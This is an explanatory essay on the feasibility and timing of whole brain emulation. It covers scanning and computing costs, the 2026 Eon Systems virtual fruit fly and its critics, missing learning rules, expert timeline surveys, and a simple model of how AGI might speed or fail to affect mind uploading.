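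The price forecasts were too optimistic. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human-scale model with the simplest kind of neuron would need about 10^19 operations per second and 20,000 GPUs (the chips used for AI). That many GPUs cost far more than a million dollars, though large data centres already have them. The chips would spend most of their time waiting for data, because moving data between them is slower than doing the arithmetic. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 GPUs. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours.

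The Fudan model did not reproduce any individual's brain. Its makers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single neurons, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has. The 2025 report's main correction to the older picture is that a lack of data, more than a lack of computing power, now holds the field back. Even a simple model neuron has hundreds of adjustable numbers, such as how quickly it recovers after firing, and researchers seldom have the measurements to set them.

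The best measurements would come from recording every neuron in a living brain at once, which nobody has done for any animal. The record for a mouse is about a million neurons, sampled about 20 times a second. Schons calculates that recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would yield 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many as the record. A human brain would require about 860,000 times as many. Light scatters in thick tissue and electrodes damage it, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to remain extremely difficult in mammals. They hope that researchers can learn from small animals how to predict what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, then apply this to larger brains. The plan is sensible, but no method for making these predictions exists yet.

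### How long would it take to scan a human brain?

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, each cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), so the whole brain has 5 × 10^17. A very fast electron microscope can record about 200 million voxels a second. One microscope would therefore need

(5 × 10^17) / (2 × 10^8) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds

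or about 80 years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take

80 × 2,400 = 192,000 microscope-years

A thousand microscopes running day and night would finish in nearly two centuries.

Published figures roughly agree. Schons cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, which estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. That is 100 microscope-years, which would raise the human total to 240,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues put the images of a mouse brain at about one exabyte and those of a human brain at 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes, so a factor of 2,400 is reasonable. All these figures are projections, because nobody has yet imaged a whole mouse brain at this resolution.

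Expansion microscopy could greatly change the total. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which swells it to as much as 20 times its original width. The synapses are then visible under an ordinary light microscope. In one demonstration, a microscope imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain in 6.5 hours, or about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. At that rate, imaging a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about 890,000 microscope-years, more than four times as long as with electron microscopes.

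Some light microscopes record voxels 56 times as quickly as the one in that demonstration, though not yet at a fine enough resolution. If researchers could combine the two techniques, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. At $250,000 each, 16,000 microscopes would cost $4 billion and could finish in a year. Expansion also lets researchers stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish. Each extra round of staining and imaging could add as much as another 16,000 microscope-years.

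People then have to check the tracing. Schons writes that correcting one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. If every neuron took 40 hours, a whole mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.4 million working years. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, cuts this work by a factor of about 80, which would still leave about 17,500 working years. Many specialists expect software to do nearly all of this work soon.

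The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 per neuron in recent work on small animals. Mapping a human connectome for a billion dollars would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. Schons extrapolates from current equipment and estimates that the first human connectome would cost about a hundred billion dollars.

### Progress by animal

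| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All | About half |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in a female brain | All | Tens of thousands |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished in 2025 | About 70,000 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre (0.2%), partly checked | About a million |
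| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre (under 0.0001%), mostly unchecked | A tiny sample, in patients |

The human sample contains about 16,000 cells, but as of the 2025 report, people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons. In the zebrafish project, researchers recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a larva as it responded to its surroundings, then scanned its brain. Such matched data is rare and valuable because it shows what a particular pattern of wiring does.

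The worm is the hardest case for optimists to explain. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, and volunteers in the OpenWorm project have been trying to build a virtual worm since 2011. The best models crawl in a realistic zigzag and respond to simple cues, but none reproduces the full range of a worm's behaviour, including how it learns about food and danger.

Schons blames the slow progress on a lack of recordings. A crawling worm swings its head quickly and bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow, so it is harder to record than some animals with far more neurons. That is a fair explanation, but there is also evidence that the wiring map leaves out something important. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that tested signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by activating one neuron with light and watching the others. Neurons also release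 chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with, so the signals often did not travel as predicted from the wiring map, and an emulation based on the wiring alone would get them wrong.

### The fly that could not remember

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body.

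Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. When the virtual fly's leg touches sugar, the program activates the matching taste neurons, and the signals spread through the connectome. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, of which a real fly has more than 1,000.

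The brain model's commands set the fly's direction and speed, while separate controllers, trained to imitate a real fly's walk, move the legs. The company compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The simulation also includes the fly's visual system, but it has little effect on what the fly does.

The virtual fly could not form a memory either, since the strengths of its connections never changed. A real fly learns to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock, but this one would respond the same way every time. Eon Systems acknowledges that plasticity, learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The virtual fly therefore did not meet Schons's standard for a brain emulation, which requires both plasticity and the effects of hormones and similar signals.

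Critics doubted that even the behaviour was good evidence. Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to the same kind of virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between them. Tuthill (2026) reports in *The digital sphinx* that the result walked very realistically, although a worm has no legs and so no wiring for walking. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network might have done as well in Eon's demonstration. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that it was not a "full blown copy of a fly".

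The worm experiment shows that lifelike walking proves nothing about the brain model, but it is a weaker objection to the evidence from feeding and grooming. In 2024, before anyone added a body, Shiu and colleagues found that stimulating the brain model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that control feeding, and they checked the model's predictions against real flies. They gave every neuron the same properties and adjusted only one overall number by trial and error (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*), so there was little room for training to produce the result. A fly's wiring evidently does determine some of its simple reflexes.

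The maps have improved since then. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the map contains 166,700 neurons. Including the nerve cord should help because it contains many of the circuits that control the legs. Eon had to replace those circuits with trained controllers.

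Within days, people connected the new map to video games such as Doom. Mineault examined the demonstrations with available code and found that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had trained on one song and could not play others. Many of the rest relied on a flexible network trained on top of the connectome, and this network could have learned the game almost regardless of the wiring underneath.

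### Why learning rules are harder to get than wiring

A connectome records a brain at one moment. People keep learning because experience changes the connections between their neurons, a process called plasticity. An emulation without plasticity might behave normally for a few minutes, but it would retain nothing from them, much like a language model with fixed weights and no notes.

Neuroscientists do know some of the rules. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection gets stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires shortly afterwards. In a simple version, a gap of *t* milliseconds strengthens the connection by

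*A* × e^(−*t*/*τ*)

where *A* is the largest possible change and *τ* describes how fast the effect fades. If *A* is 1% and *τ* is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds strengthens the connection by about 0.6%, and a gap of 60 milliseconds by only 0.05%.

An emulation would need these numbers for every type of neuron, along with data on how sleep, stress, hormones and drugs change them. It would also have to account for other processes, some of which alter a connection for less than a second, some for hours, and some of which grow or remove synapses over weeks. An electron microscope image shows the size of a synapse but very little of the molecular machinery that determines how it will change.

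Dead tissue also stays still, so a laboratory can spend years scanning it. Learning happens only in living tissue, and to study it researchers would have to follow the same synapses for hours or days while measuring the activity that changed them. The methods that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue, so they can show it at only one point in time. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but they may not learn as they would in an animal.

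Small errors in the rules could also build up. If an emulation strengthened a connection by an extra 1% each day, the connection would be about 38 times too strong after a year (1.01^365 ≈ 37.8). Real brains have mechanisms that limit such growth, and the emulation would have to copy those too. A slightly faulty emulation of a person might seem fine on the first day but become a different person over the following months.

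Success with flies may be a poor guide to what will work in mammals. Mineault points out that wiring varies little from fly to fly and largely determines what a fly's brain does, whereas learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does. Memory may also depend on more than wiring. A neuroscientist interviewed in BrainFacts' *Uploading the Brain* argues that neurons also store information by changing how easily they fire, which a connectome does not show.

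Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists about memory and brain emulation in 2024. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, but they disagreed about how finely researchers would have to measure these to read a memory. Their median estimate was a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories, rising to 62% if researchers had also recorded that animal's brain cells. Their estimates of the chance that a preserved brain would keep at least some readable memories clustered around 10% and 75%, so few were near the median of 41%. Fewer than one in twelve of the people invited took part, and those who find the idea interesting may have been more likely to finish.

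### When might it happen?

| Source | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 (median) | Worm: 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |
| Schons, 2026 (optimistic) | Fly or zebrafish: three to eight years | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Kenneth Hayworth | – | – | Probably centuries |
| Kenneth Miller, 2015 | – | – | Several centuries |

In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gave similar dates to Schons, putting human emulation a few decades away. The article is about the report that Schons led and an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote, so it is not independent support.

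Schons's date for emulating a human brain depends on success with smaller brains and allows for a delay of another 20 to 50 years. It also assumes that the cost will fall to tens of billions of dollars. Most importantly, it is not a date for mind uploading. Schons expects the first emulations to have no particular person's memories or personality, because researchers will probably have to combine data from many brains.

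The survey used a higher standard, an emulation that behaves indistinguishably from the individual it copies. This may explain why the neuroscientists gave a date of 2045 for even a worm, while Schons thinks a fly is possible by the mid-2030s. They were very unsure about humans, and their median estimates were a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200.

Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, made the best-known case for a much longer wait in a 2015 essay in the *New York Times*. He accepts that uploading may be possible in principle, but argues that reconstructing all the neurons and connections would be hard and still far from enough. His reason is that the brain works through constantly changing electrical and chemical signals, which a frozen structure may not reveal. Modelling them might require detail down to single molecules.

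The worm experiment and the missing plasticity in the Eon fly both support Miller's argument. His estimate of centuries is harder to defend, because it depends on how fast neuroscience will advance, which nobody can predict that far ahead. An upload also may not need molecular detail everywhere, since people remain recognisably themselves after general anaesthesia or a few drinks, both of which disturb many molecules in the brain.

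The learning rules may be less of an obstacle than they look. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Columbia-led Team Receives $16.75M from the BRAIN Initiative*, Miller says that "we're missing a lot" about how the cortex learns, but guesses that roughly the same rules apply throughout it. If he is right, and the rules also differ little between people, researchers would have to work them out only once, and each new upload would mainly need a new scan.

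Even Hayworth, a neuroscientist who promotes brain preservation and believes that uploading can work, told Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* that a future of uploaded people is "probably centuries away". Optimists have a poor record in this field. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led a project to simulate a rat's brain, said that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years, but seventeen years later nobody has built even a detailed artificial worm brain.

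## Does the distance to AGI make mind uploading remote?

The distance to AGI is a poor reason to think mind uploading is remote, though it may well be. Researchers could in principle copy a brain without knowing how to design an intelligent machine, and neuroscience would keep advancing even if AGI never came. AGI matters to uploading mainly because it might finish the remaining research much faster than people can. Treating uploading as remote for this reason also assumes that AGI is far away, which is much harder to defend now than ten years ago.

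### Two versions of the argument

One version of the argument is that if people can't yet build a general mind, they don't understand minds well enough to copy one. Many writers share the premise that brains are still mysterious. An article in Scientific American called the brain "far too mysterious" for people to merge with computers in the next few decades. SelfAwarePatterns' *The feasibility of mind uploading* (2015) quotes Miller, who expects uploading to take centuries: "the distance to go in understanding brain function is enormous". But neither the Scientific American article nor Miller used progress in AI to measure that distance, and the article suggested that engineers might build computers based on the brain's layout even if nobody ever uploads a mind.

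The other version of the argument is that uploading needs an enormous amount of research that only AGI could do soon, so uploading will be late if AGI is. Amodei supports part of this argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he guesses that powerful AI could fit 100 years of progress in neuroscience into five to ten. Anyone who accepts this guess and expects AGI to take a century has some reason to expect uploading to come late.

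The journalist Leonid Bershidsky argued in the opposite direction, from uploading to AI, in a March 2018 column, *Use your brain*, which TechCentral republished. He wrote that a machine as versatile as a person "would need to run a relatively faithful reconstruction of the brain". Even enthusiasts for uploading expected such a reconstruction only in the distant future, so he concluded that human-like AI was distant too. As evidence that uploading was far off, he quoted the Harvard brain scientist Sam Gershman, who pointed out that researchers had long had a worm's connectome, with only about 7,000 synapses, and still could not reconstruct the worm's memories.

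If Bershidsky were right about what AGI requires, AGI could not arrive much before uploading, and evidence that one was far away would also be evidence about the other. But he also predicted that the kind of AI in use in 2018 would never replace people at complex creative and communicative tasks. Language models have done far more than he expected without reconstructing a brain, including drafting contracts and supplying the main ideas for new algorithms. They still learn poorly on the job, so he could be right that some human abilities are very hard to reproduce without copying a brain.

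### Copying without understanding

The weakness in the understanding argument is that people can emulate a system by copying its mechanisms without understanding what they achieve. Programmers who wrote software to run old console games on modern computers had to know exactly what each instruction did to the console's memory, but they didn't have to know the rules of any game. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares uploading to "porting" a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the program's language can port it without understanding how the whole program works.

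Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, state the idea mathematically. Let *x*(*t*) be the complete state of a brain at time *t*, and let *I* be the input from its senses. The state a moment later is

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))

To run an emulation, researchers need the starting state and the rule *f*. In practice *f* would consist of a vast number of local rules, such as how a certain type of synapse responds to a signal. The equation doesn't explain why the result is intelligent. Sandberg and Bostrom think it entirely possible to learn all the parts and their interactions without discovering how they produce intelligence.

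The history of AI also counts against the understanding argument. Developers produced GPT-6 Astra by training a network, not from a theory of intelligence, and they can seldom explain its answers in detail. If people can build a fairly general system that they don't understand, progress towards AGI is a bad measure of how well they understand minds. Neuroscientists might learn nothing about synapses from an AGI built this way, and they could learn a great deal about synapses even if every attempt at AGI failed.

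### Knowing which details matter

The best reply is that copying still requires knowing what to copy. A scribe can copy a manuscript in an unknown alphabet, but has to know which marks are letters and which are stains. The Conversation lists details an upload might have to include, such as the shape of every neuron, its current voltage, the insulation on its fibres and the positions of the pumps that move ions in and out. Any of them could be critical. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation needs "some functional understanding", because researchers have to recognise which data are relevant and test whether the result works.

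Sandberg and Bostrom's hope rests on what they call scale separation, which means that large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on most of the small-scale detail. The currents in a computer chip vary slightly all the time, but a calculation depends only on whether each signal counts as a 0 or a 1, so an emulator can ignore the currents. In a turbulent fluid, the smallest eddies affect the largest ones, so an emulator can't ignore the small-scale detail. They say that if the brain turned out to be like the fluid, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

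Engineers designed chips to have this property, whereas evolution had no reason to make brains easy to copy. But brains work despite a lot of internal noise, which is some reason for optimism. Hanson argues that brain states are stable against small disturbances, so a "good enough" model of each part should exist, although it may be hard to find.

Experts still disagree about the right level of detail for simulating a brain. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most of those Sandberg and Bostrom consulted chose a level between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks small molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the molecular model would need ten million times as much computing power as the spiking network.

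So the reply is correct, but it is about neuroscience, not AGI. The same is true of Cognitive Wonderland's *Mind Uploads Aren't Happening Anytime Soon*, whose author used to record neural activity. The essay compares a connectome to the blueprint of an office building. A blueprint can show that nobody cooks meals in the broom closet, but not what business goes on in the other rooms. This limit is a much better reason to expect a long wait for mind uploading than the state of AI is.

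### A small model of the wait

The help argument holds up better, at least under some conditions. Let *D* be the number of years until uploading if AGI never arrives, *A* the number of years until AGI, and *L* the lag between AGI and uploading. Uploading then arrives after

min(*D*, *A* + *L*)

years, meaning whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose *D* is 60 and *L* is 5. These numbers are invented, but they show how the argument works.

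| Years to AGI (*A*) | Uploading with AGI's help (*A* + *L*) | Uploading without AGI (*D*) | Uploading arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 60 | 15 years |
| 40 | 45 | 60 | 45 years |
| 100 | 105 | 60 | 60 years |

If AGI is less than 55 years away (*D* − *L*), each year of delay in AGI delays uploading by a year, as in the help argument. Delays beyond 55 years make no difference, because neuroscientists would finish without AGI. Moving AGI from 40 years away to 100 therefore delays uploading by only 15 years.

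So even if we were certain that AGI was a century away, it would not follow that uploading was too. For that, *D* would also have to be at least a century, and the evidence for a large *D* has to come from neuroscience. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a median date of 2125 for a human emulation, which would make *D* about 100 years. But their dates may allow for some help from AI, in which case the true *D* would be larger.

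The model treats the lag as fixed, but it would be shorter if AGI arrived later, because neuroscience would continue in the meantime and leave less for AGI to do. Suppose AGI makes research ten times as fast, the lower end of Amodei's guess. If AGI arrives after 10 of the 60 years, the remaining 50 years of work take five, and uploading arrives after 15 years, as in the table. If AGI arrives after 40 years, the remaining 20 years of work take two, and uploading arrives after 42 years instead of 45.

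Useful AI doesn't have to be general, either. The program that cuts the work of checking traced neurons by a factor of about 80 is narrow AI. *D* therefore already includes a lot of help from machines, and it will shrink as they improve, whether or not they count as AGI. The claim that *only* AGI could do the work soon is probably too strong.

AGI could also be a long way off for reasons unrelated to how hard minds are to understand. For example, governments might agree to stop developing it because they think it is too dangerous. *A* would then be large, but brain research could continue, and uploading might come first.

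### How long after AGI?

If AGI arrived tomorrow, developing mind uploading would probably still take at least a year, because much of the work is physical. An AGI could design experiments almost instantly, but cells and chemicals would react no faster than they do now.

Researchers would first need the rules by which neurons learn. One way to get them is to grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and examine how their molecules change. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and no algorithm can speed this up. A million measurements might cost about $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and nobody knows how many would be enough. An AGI might instead simulate synapses molecule by molecule. With present methods this costs at least a thousand times as much per measurement, but better algorithms could lower the cost.

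The next step would be at least one complete trial on a mouse. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers could not rescan it if they later found that they had failed to record an important protein, and it would be much better to make that mistake on a mouse than on a person.

Only then would it make sense to scan a person. Using expansion microscopy, technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, then swell, stain and photograph each one. At an hour and a half of handling per block, the work would take 1.8 million hours, or a year for about 1,000 people or equivalent robots. Spending more could shorten the scanning, since twelve times as many microscopes could do a year's imaging in a month. But the chemical preparation would still take several weeks, no matter how many laboratories shared the work.

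Six months might be enough if every stage worked the first time. A year or more seems more likely, and testing could add a lot of time. If an emulated mouse runs at the speed of a real one, checking that its memory still works properly after a year takes a year.

Amodei expects a longer lag. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technological and societal obstacles will probably delay it past the five to ten years in which he expects AI to do a century's worth of neuroscience. This implies either that uploading is more than a century of ordinary research away, or that AI can't do much to speed up progress on some of the obstacles.

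The argument that AGI would help bring about mind uploading is weaker if the lag between the two, *L*, is long. If *L* were 30 years instead of 5, an AGI that arrived in 40 years would make no difference, because uploading with its help would take until year 70, and neuroscientists working without it would finish in year 60.

The lag may depend on whether anyone can invent much smaller instruments. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that emulation is unlikely without nanoscale probes that can watch synapses at work in a living brain. Much of the brain's processing happens inside cells, and neurons in a dish may behave differently from neurons in a head. Cognitive Wonderland reaches a similar conclusion from experience with electrodes, which can't reach deep neurons without destroying the ones above. It regards swarms of tiny recording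 devices as science fiction.

Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed doing without such probes by combining automated scans of dead tissue with laboratory experiments on living neurons, and refining the models until the two agreed. Expansion microscopy has since made this more plausible by showing individual proteins at synapses, but it still works only on dead tissue, so it doesn't resolve Eth's main objection. If he is right, the help argument becomes stronger, because an AGI might save decades on a problem like inventing a new instrument.

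### Which comes first?

Hanson's 1994 essay gave the classic reason to expect uploads before AGI. It argued that computers might match the brain's processing power long before anyone knew how to program them with human intelligence. If neuroscientists had good models of the brain's small parts by then, they could copy a human brain instead of writing such a program themselves. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by emulated people, where nobody has built AGI any other way.

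Eth points out how much this scenario assumes. Emulations would have to become cheaper than human workers and take over most jobs before anyone, including the emulations themselves, designed an AGI.

Participants at a 2011 workshop on AI estimated an 85% chance that brain-inspired AI would arrive before brain emulation. Eth's paper suggests a good reason to expect this order. Brain-inspired AI needs the general principles by which the brain processes information, while an emulation needs the details. Researchers who discovered the principles first could fill in the rest with their own algorithms.

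In an online discussion of the workshop's report, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, one reader doubted this, arguing that someone who knows how a neuron works is about as far from building a brain-like AI as someone who knows how a transistor works is from building an ordinary one. Another reader replied that evolution had shaped neurons, unlike transistors, to produce intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to put them together. The reply is fair, but the brain helps as an example only if someone can read it, and nobody could do that in 2011.

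Most progress in AI since then has come by neither route. The idea of a neural network came from biology, but the improvements behind today's language models drew very little on neuroscience. Eth would call these models a step towards "de novo" AGI, which people design from the ground up. The workshop's 85% was about brain-inspired AI, so it is still untested. But it also implied more broadly that some kind of AGI would arrive before emulation, and that looks much more likely now than it did in 2011.

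The difference in resources also suggests that AGI will arrive before brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Emulation could still come first if governments halted AI development, or if somebody spent as much on emulation as companies now spend on data centres, but neither seems likely.

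### An upload would itself be an AGI

In one sense, a long wait for AGI would guarantee a long wait for uploading. A working emulation of a well-educated adult would have that adult's range of abilities and learn as quickly, so it would almost automatically meet the definitions of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues and by ARC Prize. (It might not meet OpenAI's, because one emulated bookkeeper could not outperform people at most kinds of work.) Sandberg said in a 2009 talk that a timescale for brain emulation therefore "puts a time limit on ai".

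It follows that if no AGI *of any kind* will exist for a century, uploads won't either. This is valid but useless as an argument, because nobody can be confident of the premise without first ruling out uploads on other grounds. Predictions of a distant AGI usually rest on how hard it is to design one, which *A* represents in the model. If *A* is 100 and *D* is 60, the first AGI would be an upload, 40 years before the first designed AGI.

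Achieving AGI would not imply that mind uploading is possible, because an AGI need not be a copy of anybody, even if it is a brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which can learn and behave in all the ways people can, from an individual one, which keeps most of a particular person's memories. Schons expects the generic kind first. Researchers could build an AGI from brain data and still be unable to upload anyone.

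### Aircraft and birds

Some people make the opposite mistake and treat every advance in AI as a step towards uploading. An article in The Conversation compares AI to aeronautics and neuroscience to ornithology. The first would-be aviators imitated birds, but engineers gave this up long ago and built aircraft that fly faster and carry more. Understanding birds still requires studying them. The article argues that expecting uploading because AI is improving is like gluing feathers on an aeroplane and calling it an artificial bird.

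The comparison has held up. AI has settled famous problems in mathematics without anyone measuring synapses. Brain mapping has progressed too. In 2018, according to Bershidsky, even the optimists behind Nectome, a company that preserves brains, did not expect the first reconstruction of a 10,000-neuron network until between 2021 and 2024. Researchers have since mapped the brain of a fruit fly, which has about 14 times as many neurons. But nobody can read a memory from the map, and a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

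The analogy is a little too strict, because AI does help with work such as tracing neurons and occasionally provides an idea about how brains compute. Amodei mentions a mechanism that researchers found in artificial networks and others later found in mouse brains. But the field lacks measurements most of all, and tools and ideas don't replace them.

### Now that AI is far ahead

The help argument used to be a reason to expect uploading late, but the rapid progress of AI has made it a reason for anyone who thinks AGI is near to expect uploading earlier than neuroscientists do. If AGI arrives in 2050, the median date in the expert survey on condition that it comes this century, and uploading follows five years later, uploading would arrive 70 years before the neuroscientists' median date of 2125. Five years is probably too optimistic, but even with a 30-year lag, uploading would arrive in 2080.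 The length of the lag now matters more for uploading than the date of AGI.

The lag also depends on whether anyone would pay for uploading. In Hanson's scenario, companies fund it because uploads are productive workers and no other machine can replace them. An AGI would remove that motive. Schons estimates that an emulation using the simplest kind of model neuron would need 20,000 GPUs. If each GPU rents for about $2 an hour, an hour of the emulation's work at normal speed would cost $40,000, around 200 times the hourly rate of a well-paid professional. AGI would presumably have to cost less than the professional to be worth using. The remaining customers would be scientists and people who want to outlive their bodies. Some of the latter are very rich, but Schons estimates that the project would cost about a hundred billion dollars with current equipment.
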